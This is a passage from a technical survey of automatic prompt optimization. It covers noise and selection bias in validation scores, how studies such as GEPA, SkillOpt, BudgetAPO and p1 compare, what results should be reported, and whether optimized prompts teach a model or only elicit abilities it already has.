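$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat r]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ² is the variance of the score from one episode to the next. More rollouts make the estimate more accurate, while a single pass remains limited to what the recorded rollouts contain. The second comparison partly supports this. With extra validation tasks, GEPA took the lead on the shop tasks and SkillOpt on telecom, though SkillOpt's telecom run cost $74.70. One pass then had the best score only on the household tasks, for which there was no second run. But the extra tasks did not help GEPA on telecom or spreadsheets.

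One pass counts as optimization only in the loose mathematical sense, which also covers using a formula to find the minimum of a parabola. The pass looks for a high-scoring prompt but, unlike the formula, isn't guaranteed to succeed. It doesn't meet Flint's definition because nothing in the procedure would repair the finished prompt if someone damaged it.

### Selection without reflection

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested the opposite simplification, a search that keeps the selection but removes the feedback on earlier prompts. In each round, the program:

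1. picks a few training examples at random;
2. asks an unchanged model to write a prompt based on them;
3. scores the prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation tasks;
4. keeps it if it beats the best so far.

The proposer never receives earlier prompts, scores or transcripts. The table compares this simple search with other optimizers on GEPA's six benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 Mini as both proposer and executor.

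| Task | Unoptimized | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average score | 50.2 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Average rollouts | none | 3,936 | 3,936 | 1,761 |
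| Average cost | $0.43 | $10.84 | $11.34 | $7.70 |

The simple search tied with GEPA on average, using fewer than half the rollouts at about two-thirds of the cost. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA was ahead by 0.4 points. These were single runs with unequal budgets, and the tie depends on Chen's decision to report a 7,068-rollout run on HoVer because the simple search scored only 45.7 with 620 rollouts. With the shorter run, the simple search's average would have been 59.6.

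Longer runs did not always help. On HotpotQA, six times as many rollouts raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 59.0 to 63.7 but lowered Qwen3 8B from 61.3 to 60.3. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score. The gap between validation and test scores was largest on IFBench, where a prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test, so it did much better on the loop's objective than on what the developer wanted.

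Chen also tested StablePrompt, which uses the reinforcement learning method PPO to train the model that writes the prompts. Accuracy on a group of classification tasks was 77.1% without that training and 76.7% with it, and leaving it out cut the cost to about a third. PPO still raised scores by 1.8 points on a broad test of knowledge and by 2.3 points on tasks with open-ended answers.

These results seem to conflict with Yang and Shi's finding that a loop should build on its best prompt, probably because the tasks differ. Several of Yang and Shi's tasks depend on a dozen separate facts, and the proposer receives only a few at a time. On Chen's benchmarks, one good set of general instructions may be enough, so a loop can find it by making many independent attempts.

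### Where the search takes place

In the random-string experiment, the outer program does all the searching. In the simple search, the proposer contributes its general knowledge of how to write prompts, but only the outer program compares them. Yang and Shi tested the proposer's contribution by replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with the larger GPT-4.1 on three tasks, and accuracy did not improve noticeably under any of the five conditions. With the larger model as proposer, building on the best prompt still added 38 points. On those tasks, progress came mainly from the outer program saving and reusing good prompts.

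Coding-Agent Skill Distillation has no outer search, so any search must happen in the proposer. The agent averaged 34 actions per run, alternating between counting errors and reading individual episodes to find explanations for the failures. Its recorded actions don't show whether it also compared possible prompts against an internal objective. If it did, Hubinger and colleagues would call it a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned model that is itself an optimizer. The original training of its weights, not the prompt loop, would have produced it.

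GEPA may involve both kinds of search. Flint warns that the question of which part of a system does the optimizing may have no answer. A person needs a liver to earn money, but that doesn't make the liver an optimizer of income. But researchers can test the parts of a prompt loop by replacing the proposer, removing the selection or resetting the prompt, and measuring how each change affects performance. So far, the outer search appears to matter most when a prompt needs more facts than the proposer can learn from one batch of feedback.

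## Telling a better prompt from a lucky one

A loop keeps the prompts with the highest scores, but a prompt can score well by luck rather than because it is better. Each score comes from a limited number of tasks, and the executor's output is partly random. (A prompt that exploits a flawed metric is a different problem, because its high score would recur on new tasks.) Several studies from 2026 measured how much of the apparent improvement is due to luck.

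### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose a loop tests ten prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. Scores of 43% and 57% are both unremarkable. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 11 points. The winner will look like a prompt with 61% accuracy, although it is no better than the other nine.

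The figure 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. This average grows slowly with the number of prompts, while the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The table shows how many points the winner's score is overstated by on average, still assuming a true accuracy of 50%.

| Prompts compared | 50 tasks | 300 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
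|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Most loops test every prompt on the same tasks, so some of the luck affects all the scores alike. An easy set of tasks, for example, raises them all. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for ten prompts and 50 tasks falls from 10.9 points to 7.7.

Selection still helps when the prompts really differ. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation τ of 3 points, and the standard error σ is again 7.1 points. With normally distributed values, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

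$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{9}{9+50}\approx 0.15$$

The winner among ten prompts would score about 12 points above the average but would actually be only about 2 points better. Choosing it is still the right decision, but its score overstates its quality.

### A gain that disappeared on the test set

The method in *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into sections, lets developers freeze some of them, and revises the others using written criticism. It keeps a small group of the best prompts without rescoring them, so the best validation score can never fall during a run and can rise even when the prompts are not improving.

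The executor, Gemma 3 27B, sorted film-review snippets into five levels of sentiment. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Prompt | 300 validation tasks | 2,210 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| Returned by the search | 59.9% | 56.3% |
| Gain | 5.9 | 0.1 |

The researchers attribute the difference to selection on noise. These were the only repeated runs for which they had both scores for the returned prompt, so nobody knows how typical the result is.

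In the paper's main results for the same dataset and executor, SPLICE scored 59.2% and a published baseline scored 44.6%. SPLICE's seed prompt scored 56.2% in the repeated runs, so most of the 14.6-point difference may come from a better starting prompt.

Acharya and colleagues also calculate how far validation scores can stray from the truth. If someone writes *N* prompts in advance and scores them all on *n* tasks, then with 95% probability every score is within this distance of its true value:

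$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 500 tasks, the margin is 6.1 points for one prompt and 10.3 points for about 1,000 prompts written in advance. But a loop uses the scores to decide which prompts to revise, so later prompts depend partly on earlier luck. The margin the researchers could prove for this case was more than 24 points, which is too wide to be useful.

*N* has to include the discarded prompts. Suppose a loop scores 1,000 equally good prompts and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Those ten include the luckiest of the 1,000, so a correction for only ten prompts would be far too small.

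### Choosing the winner on the test set

A test set gives a fair estimate of a prompt's performance only if nobody uses it to choose the prompt. If researchers test the prompts from many optimizers and report the best result, they have selected on the test set too. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how much this matters on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that the executor classifies as toxic or not.

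They tested 36 prompts with Gemma 3 12B: 25 from optimizers and 11 one-line edits of the seed prompt that made it stricter or more lenient. Their metric was worst-group accuracy. They divided the comments into eight groups by the identity mentioned, such as a religion or race, averaged the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on non-toxic comments within each group, and took the lowest average.

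To estimate how large a gain chance could produce, they redrew the test examples at random 4,000 times. In each redraw, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its redrawn gain, leaving only random variation, and recorded the largest of the 36 results. This largest chance gain averaged 0.027, or 2.7 points. The best prompt's observed gain was only 0.019, which chance matched or exceeded in 74% of the redraws.

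Many of the prompts made the executor more or less likely to label a comment toxic, which raised accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other. But no prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test set, and five significantly lowered it.

The same check can confirm a real gain. On MultiNLI, where the executor decides whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points. Chance alone would give an average gain of 1.4 points, and only 1.4% of redraws produced a gain of at least 3.8 points.

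Worst-group accuracy is especially noisy because each group contains only part of the test set, and only the lowest group's accuracy counts. When Marchenko and Somov treated the MultiNLI test set as one group, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts showed significant gains. When they split the same examples into ten random groups, typically none did.

The worst-group score can also hide an improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, which originally had the lowest accuracy, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

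Even the gains that passed these checks depended on the executor. On Gemma, four optimized prompts significantly helped the group that had started worst. None of these gains held on GPT-4o Mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts did significant harm on at least one of those models. If a gain came from luck in the original measurement, it would shrink toward zero on a new model but would not normally become a significant loss. So the optimizers had probably fitted those two prompts to Gemma's particular errors.

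### Tasks fixed and tasks broken

A net gain can also hide many changes in both directions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts the test tasks that a new prompt fixes and those it breaks, across five benchmarks and two executors. In five of nine configurations, the number of tasks fixed or broken was at least five times the net change.

One configuration used GPT-4.1 Mini to decide whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law. Prompt optimization raised the number of correct answers from 19 to 24 out of 25 on the validation set, but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 on the test set. The new prompt corrected seven wrong answers on the test set but introduced six new errors.

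If two prompts are equally good, a task whose result changes is as likely to improve as to get worse, so a seven-to-six split is no evidence of improvement. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini's new prompt fixed twelve tasks and broke two. If the old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

Across the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test, so the test gain was about 66% of the validation gain. (The paper's conclusion gives 61%, which doesn't match its tables.) The proposer also had access to the validation tasks in these runs, so the gap may reflect rules fitted to those tasks as well as lucky selection. In a separate check, accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when the proposer was given them and 73.4%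 when it wasn't.

Each configuration had one run, and most of the test sets held 30 to 66 tasks. Some answers also changed when the researchers reran the same prompt, so changes to the prompt did not cause every difference in the answers.

### When prompts differ enough to tell apart

Noise matters less when the prompts differ a lot. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, use this to explain why prompt optimization works on some tasks and fails on others. Suppose *N* prompts each get *M* responses on each of *K* training tasks, and each response is right or wrong. The expected variance of the prompts' measured scores has two parts:

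$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{avg}_{n,k}\big[q_{nk}(1-q_{nk})\big]}{KM}}_{\text{between responses}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_{n}\big[(p_n-\bar p)^2\big]}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

Here avg is an average over the prompts *n* or over both prompts and tasks *k*, depending on its subscript. The executor solves task *k* under prompt *n* with probability *q<sub>nk</sub>*, *p<sub>n</sub>* is the average of *q<sub>nk</sub>* over the tasks, and *p̄* is the average of *p<sub>n</sub>* over all prompts. The first part is noise from the executor's randomness, and it shrinks as the number of responses per prompt, *KM*, grows. The second part is the real difference between prompts, which the loop needs to detect.

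Using more training tasks reduces the noise in a comparison between two prompts, but it can also reduce the real difference between their average scores. Suppose a model solves one task 80% of the time with prompt A and 20% of the time with prompt B, and these rates are reversed on a second task. Either task alone would show a clear difference, but both prompts average 50% across the two tasks.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern in competition mathematics. They wrote 16 prompts and collected 128 responses from Qwen3-4B to each prompt on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The variance between prompts was smaller than the variance between responses, and the ratio of the first to the second fell as they included more problems. On IFBench, prompts differed more, and a prompt that helped with one task usually helped with others. The ratio stayed about constant as the number of tasks grew,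 provided each task got the same number of responses.

The p1 method trains only on the tasks that best distinguish between the prompts. Like StablePrompt, it trains the proposer with reinforcement learning and keeps the executor fixed. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 after optimization on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 responses per problem.

| Method | Training problems | AIME 2025 accuracy |
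|---|---|---|
| No optimization | none | 47.03% |
| GEPA | 15, plus 15 for validation | 46.87% |
| Reinforcement learning | all 30 | 47.24% |
| p1 | 4 | 48.23% |
| p1 | 2 (first pair) | 54.01% |
| p1 | 2 (second pair) | 50.10% |
| p1 | 1 (two separate runs) | 47.81% and 44.95% |

The runs on two problems and on all 30 used about the same number of responses per prompt (32 and 30), so sample size cannot explain the difference. The best prompt told the executor to write out its raw thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, which is useful for almost any mathematics problem. Training on one problem was not enough, because the training score rose but the test score barely moved or fell.

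The 54.01% score is the best of five p1 results on a test of only 30 problems, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the same prompt also did best on three other sets of competition problems. The benefit was much smaller with Qwen3-1.7B, whose best result rose from 35.63% to 36.98%. GEPA did not improve when given the first pair of problems as its training or validation set. On IFBench, p1 did worse with fewer tasks, scoring 37.4% with 16 and 35.4% with one, compared with 39.5% from training on all 64.

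The formula treats the training tasks as fixed, so it leaves out the other source of luck, which is whether those tasks represent new ones. Two well-chosen problems can make prompts easy to tell apart without showing which prompt will do better on new tasks.

### Dividing a small budget

With a small budget, developers have to choose between measuring a few prompts well and trying many prompts roughly. BudgetAPO, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, makes that choice from a quick measurement of the noise. It runs the seed prompt on 16 tasks and calculates the standard deviation of the scores, σ. It then sets the number of tasks for later comparisons to

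$$s=\left(\frac{\sigma}{0.10}\right)^2$$

with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30. The aim is a standard error of 10 points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, σ was about 0.48, so the formula gives 23 tasks. Ten tasks would leave a standard error of 15 points. With a budget of 250 executor calls and two new prompts per round, 10 tasks per prompt allow 11 rounds, while 25 tasks allow only four.

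BudgetAPO scores every prompt on the same tasks. For a new prompt *c* and the current prompt *p*, the variance of the difference in their scores on one task is

$$\sigma_c^2+\sigma_p^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,p)$$

If both prompts tend to succeed on the same tasks, the covariance is positive and the comparison is more precise. If both prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.5, testing them on the same 23 tasks reduces the standard error of the difference from 14 points to 10. But because every comparison uses the same tasks, the final prompt can still be one that happens to suit them.

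Over seven benchmarks and five executors, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5% on the test sets with 250 calls, compared with 61.5% for OPRO, 59.9% for GEPA and 59.0% for the seed prompt. In tests with Gemma 4 31B, using a fixed 20 tasks instead of an adaptive number lowered the average score by 1.8 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from HotpotQA, where BudgetAPO used the minimum of ten tasks in every run. Scores from ten tasks are less precise than scores from 20, so its advantage there probably came from trying more prompts.

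GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, and BudgetAPO did so in 13%. GEPA first scored the seed on a validation set of up to 300 tasks, which could use up the whole budget. With GPT-OSS-20B as the executor, GEPA's average score rose from about 60% to 64.3% when the budget reached 350 calls, enough to finish this scoring on five of the seven benchmarks. The low scores at 250 calls are therefore weak evidence about GEPA's ability to write good prompts. Returning the seed also avoids the risk of returning a worse prompt. MIPROv2 always returned a new prompt, and 27% of its prompts scored more than a point below the seed.

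### Six optimizers on chess puzzles

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of tasks and also found that optimization left some prompts unchanged. They used 559 chess puzzles for optimization and another 559 for testing, and ran each of six optimizers three times on each of eight executors. A program can score the puzzles with little computation by comparing moves, and researchers can draw new puzzles from recent games when the old ones become too familiar.

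In four of the 47 combinations of optimizer and model that the researchers could run, all three runs returned the seed prompt. The four were COPRO with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Muse Spark 1.2, and two other DSPy optimizers, SIMBA and a random search over demonstrations, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Sixteen of the other 43 combinations had a lower average test score than the seed. The worst was a set of bootstrapped demonstrations that reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. The largest gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with SIMBA.

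Lesort and colleagues marked 14 gains across four executors as statistically significant. They did not adjust for the number of comparisons, but if no prompt had any effect, only about two of the 43 tests would pass their threshold by chance. Most of the 14 gains are therefore probably not due to chance, but a few are very small. COPRO raised Jev 1.13's score from 7.27% to 7.69%, which is two or three more puzzles out of 559. This counted as significant because the three runs gave nearly identical scores. The gain would probably recur on these puzzles, but a different set of 559 could easily move a score by a percentage point.

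### What a comparison should report

A reader can judge a claimed improvement only if the researchers report:

- the validation and test scores of both the seed prompt and the returned prompt, all from the same setup;
- how many prompts competed, including discarded ones and those from other methods or settings, and how large a gain chance would give the best of that many;
- how many test tasks the new prompt fixed and how many it broke;
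- the results of several complete runs, including those that returned the seed or did worse than it;
- the total number of executor calls, with validation included for every method;
- whether the error bars cover variation between runs, between tasks or both.

The test set also has to be large enough for the gain in question. If a new prompt changes the result on a quarter of the tasks, as was common in the small test sets of *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the standard error of the net gain on *n* tasks is about

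$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

With 50 tasks, the standard error is 7 points. For a gain of 3 points to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 1,100 tasks. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, and sampling more responses per problem reduces the noise from the executor but doesn't add problems.

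## In what sense the loop is training

Researchers often use training terms to describe prompt optimization. Agrawal and colleagues list a system's prompts beside its weights as "learnable parameters". SkillOpt treats a text file of advice as the only trainable part of an agent and uses a "textual learning rate" to limit the number of edits per step.

Calling a process "training" implies that scored experience caused a change in behavior, that the change persists after the episodes that produced it, that it helps on new tasks, and that the model can now do something it couldn't do before. Prompt loops usually satisfy the first two claims and often the third. Researchers disagree about the fourth, whether a prompt can give a model new abilities.

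### What crosses from one episode to the next

When an episode ends, the program discards the executor's context, including the task, the search results and the executor's reasoning. The weights stay the same, so only the prompt carries lessons into the next episode.

During the run, GEPA stores every accepted candidate, its score on each validation task and the candidate it came from. The proposer has no memory between requests, so it receives only what the program includes in each one. After the run, the developer can delete all the stored records and use the winning prompt alone.

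A lesson can be lost at several points in prompt optimization. The transcript or feedback has to contain some sign of it, and the proposer has to notice it and put it into words. The new prompt then has to pass the acceptance test, and the executor has to follow it. GRPO changes token probabilities directly, without anyone having to state what the model should do differently, so it can store habits that would be hard to describe.

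Corrections made within a single conversation don't carry over to the next. In Agrawal and colleagues' chip-programming experiment, GPT-4o corrected each program over several rounds but started the next one without any record of its earlier errors. Adding a single prompt from GEPA to the same procedure raised the average use of the chip's capacity from 4.25% to 26.85%, without any lookups in the manuals. GEPA had optimized the prompt on the same programming tasks, so this is evidence that lessons persist, but not that they generalize.

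| Method | What changes | What remains for the next task | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement in one conversation | The context | Nothing | End the conversation |
| Prompt optimization | The prompt | The new text | Restore the old text |
| Weight training | The weights | The new weights | Restore a saved copy |

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) call prompts "fast weights" and the model's parameters "slow weights". Developers can easily change a prompt for each task, while changing the parameters affects every task the model performs.

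### Experience, good and bad

If a model rewrites a prompt without seeing any tasks, and nobody tests the result, the new prompt reflects only what the model already knew, not scored experience. A loop can also end without changing the prompt. When GEPA returned the seed prompt for Qwen on HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues got 500 test responses identical to the original ones.

Experience can also lead to a harmful change. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 proposed edits. The edit favored answers that kept their qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". It raised the score on the selection tasks by 0.8 points, but the resulting skill file scored 6.2 points below the baseline on the test.

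SkillOpt's file for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, mixed general strategies with fragments of particular training problems, such as one about distances to opposite corners of an octahedron and one about a right triangle with sides 8, 15 and 17. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 6 points, from 78% to 84%, on the 50 selection problems but by only 0.4 points on the test. The fragments were probably useless on new problems, and the selection gain was small enough to be luck. GEPA's gains on the same test problems were statistically significant for both models after a correction for multiple comparisons.

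### Moving prompts to another model

Developers can copy an optimized prompt to a model with a different architecture, but they can't transfer weight changes this way. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts with Qwen3 8B as both executor and proposer, then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Seed prompts | Prompts optimized with Qwen3 8B | Prompts optimized with GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
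| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The transferred prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.00 points, about three-quarters of the gain from prompts optimized directly for that model. About half of the total gain across tasks came from HotpotQA. Without that task, the average gain would be 5.3 points.

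GPT-4.1 Mini was not used to write these prompts, so they must contain something useful to more than one model. On HotpotQA, this is probably the description of how the two searches fit together, which is the same for any model. Transfer was smallest on the mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Marchenko and Somov's classification prompts, which mostly corrected one model's tendency to over- or underuse a label, did not transfer reliably.

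### Teaching or eliciting

A prompt *elicits* an ability that the model already had but did not use reliably, and *teaches* when it adds something the model lacked. Test accuracy rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

The same problem exists for weight training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much predictive information a model's parameters gain from training data. The method adds up the bits needed to encode each training example as the model learns, then subtracts the bits needed to encode the same data with the finished model.

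An older experiment found that tuned prompts absorb information too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tuned prefixes for a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had no language skills to elicit. The model's accuracy was well above chance but barely better than always choosing the most common label, so the prefixes had apparently learned which label was most common.

### Why a prefix cannot redirect attention

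*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) argues on theoretical grounds that prompts mainly elicit abilities the model already has. It studies *prefix-tuning*, which adds adjustable vectors to the input of every layer, whereas a *soft prompt* adds them only at the first layer. Any text prompt can be rewritten as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so a text prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

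The argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the standard design for language models) combines information from different positions in a text. At position *i*, an attention layer gives each position *j* a share of attention *A<sub>ij</sub>*, and these shares add up to 1. If a prefix of one vector takes the share *a<sub>i</sub>*, the others become

$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

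Suppose three words receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. If the prefix takes half of it, they receive 30%, 15% and 5%. The prefix has reduced all three shares but has not changed their ratios. The layer's output at that position becomes

$$t'_i=a_i\,v+(1-a_i)\,t_i$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the original output and *v* is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the task. The prefix can push the output in a fixed direction, but it can't make the layer look for different things in the text. Weight training can do both.

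Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all the weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while tuning a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

Another model had learned to sort numbers in either order and to add one or two to each number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for any one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. With a larger model trained on the same four tasks, prefixes reached 93% on a new combination, sorting and then adding one, but only 1% on counting how often each number appeared, which required a skill the model had not learned.

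The exact result applies to a single attention layer with a fixed input. A prefix changes that layer's output, which can alter attention in the next layer, though in a more limited way than weight training can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably but performed badly, so it looks for a different cause. Both findings may be right, because a prefix can take most of the attention in a layer without changing the ratios among the other positions.

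It's also unclear how far the toy experiments apply to current models. A large model has many more skills to combine than a transformer trained on four tasks. The small models had to answer immediately, while modern executors can write out intermediate steps.

### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They treat a trained model as an ideal predictor that has seen many tasks and uses its input to infer which one it now faces. By Bayes' rule, the probability it gives to task τ after reading prompt *s* is

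$$P(\tau\mid s)\propto P(s\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)$$

In this account, a prompt helps the model choose among tasks it already knows but never adds a new one. A suitable prompt can raise a task's probability *P*(τ) if the training data made it positive, but no prompt can raise it from zero.

The researchers trained networks on flips of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, then adapted them to a coin with probability 0.2. A short prompt of ordinary tokens, here heads and tails, can only approximate that probability. After six flips, an ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads as (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.25 if one flip was heads, and 0.125 if none were. With a soft prompt of six vectors, the networks' predictions were nearly optimal.

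The researchers then mixed sequences from two coins, one with probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8. Changing the weights could fully adapt the networks to this mixture, but neither text nor soft prompts could, because a long series of flips makes the predictor settle on one probability.

Nobody knows exactly which tasks a large language model's training data covered. An unfamiliar company's rules for routing support tickets are new to the model, but following rules stated in a prompt is a very familiar task. A prompt can therefore make new behavior possible by supplying facts that the model can apply using a skill it already has.

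### What some prompt could do in principle

Other theoretical results seem to point the opposite way. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is *Turing-complete*, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any function a computer can, given the right prompt.

The proof turns the prompt into a program made of very simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing 0 or 1, or jumping to another instruction. The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output. Qiu and colleagues designed the transformer's weights to do this. A processor can likewise run any program, but it can't do a particular job until someone writes the program for it.

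Results on *universal approximation* show that some transformers can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired, given a suitable prompt. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a single attention head (one of the units in an attention layer) is enough with prefix-tuning. But *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) identifies datasets that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn through its prompt.

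Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that the network need not be trained at all. They used a single attention layer with random weights and a soft prompt with one vector for each known point *x<sub>i</sub>* and its value *y<sub>i</sub>*. For a new point *x*, the network outputs approximately

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)},\qquad k(x,x_i)=e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}$$

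This is an average of the known values, weighted toward nearby points, and *h* sets how near they must be. All the knowledge of the function is in the prompt, and the network only does the averaging. Petrov and colleagues make a similar point about their proof that one vector can control every response a transformer gives. They say the vector works as a lookup table, and someone who already had the table wouldn't need a learning algorithm.

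### Why possible prompts may never be found

None of these results shows what a loop such as GEPA will find. Qiu and colleagues' proof relies on specially designed weights, and Hsu and Lai's relies on soft prompts, which contain much more information than text. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V<sup>V</sup>* ways to assign an output token to each input token. A one-token text prompt can select at most *V* of them, while Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer in which one soft vector can select any of them.

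Even when a good text prompt exists, finding it may be hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that finding the best text prompt of limited length for a given transformer and set of tasks is *NP-hard*, even for a single question and answer. No known method solves every such problem efficiently, but this worst-case result doesn't rule out finding good prompts for ordinary models and tasks.

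A loop also needs partial progress to raise the score. Half of a working program usually scores the same as no program, so selecting by score gives no guidance toward the other half. Proposer models write the kinds of advice that appeared in their training data, which makes some useful prompts easy to reach and many possible ones very unlikely.

### The 18 corrected answers

Giummarra and colleagues' two-model study shows how much a score can rise without clear evidence of a new ability. GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy on 250 problems from MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. It corrected 18 answers and made four correct ones wrong, and the researchers examined each change.

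In 12 of the 18 cases, DeepSeek had originally used its whole allowance of 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to output only the boxed answer, and average output fell from 1,104 to 727 tokens. In the other six, DeepSeek's answer had been mathematically correct but in a form the metric rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The prompt required exact values, such as 12π instead of 37.7, and specified the form of multiple-choice answers.

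The researchers found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics, but they couldn't check the reasoning behind the 12 missing answers, so the prompt may also have led DeepSeek to a shorter or better solution.

With Qwen, GEPA corrected 22 wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong. The paper attributes the gain to more correct answers rather than fewer timeouts, because only one request timed out under each prompt. But a request counted as complete even if the model ran out of tokens before answering, as DeepSeek had in all 12 of those cases. Qwen's new prompt also included instructions to limit its working and avoid loops, so part of its gain may have come from running out of tokens less often.

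Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA in reverse, to find instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins with a correct description of the answer format. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the format's placeholder text instead of filling in its answer. The prompt changed how the model answered while leaving the weights behind its mathematical ability unchanged.

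### Facts the executor did not have

Elicitation doesn't explain every gain. In Yang and Shi's bank task, the executor couldn't have guessed the names of the 12 categories, and accuracy rose as the loop added them to the prompt. Similarly, GPT-4o could already write code, but the chip-programming prompt gave it technical rules for the chip that it had not been applying on its own.

In both cases, the model and prompt together could do something the model could not reliably do alone. This resembles giving a competent programmer a manual, which is teaching in the everyday sense. Petrov and colleagues' counting task is different, because their model had no skill that the prefix could use. The evidence suggests that prompts can teach a model facts and procedures it can follow, but gives little reason to expect them to create a basic skill.

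### Removing a prompt

If a developer removes an optimized prompt, the executor returns to its earlier behavior, because its weights never changed. The developer can also use the prompt for only some requests. Weight training is reversible too if the developer saves a copy of the old weights. LoRA, the method Agrawal and colleagues used for GRPO, stores its changes in a small separate set of weights that developers can switch off. Deleting one rule from a prompt is much easier than removing one lesson from a set of weights while keeping the others.

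Weight changes can also affect later learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then started new training on a fact-checking task. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there until the run ended at step 400. A model first trained on physics reached 19.9%. Changing a prompt can't cause this kind of damage, although a bad prompt can hurt performance while it's in use.

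### How much a prompt can hold

A prompt has much less room than a set of weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens can hold at most

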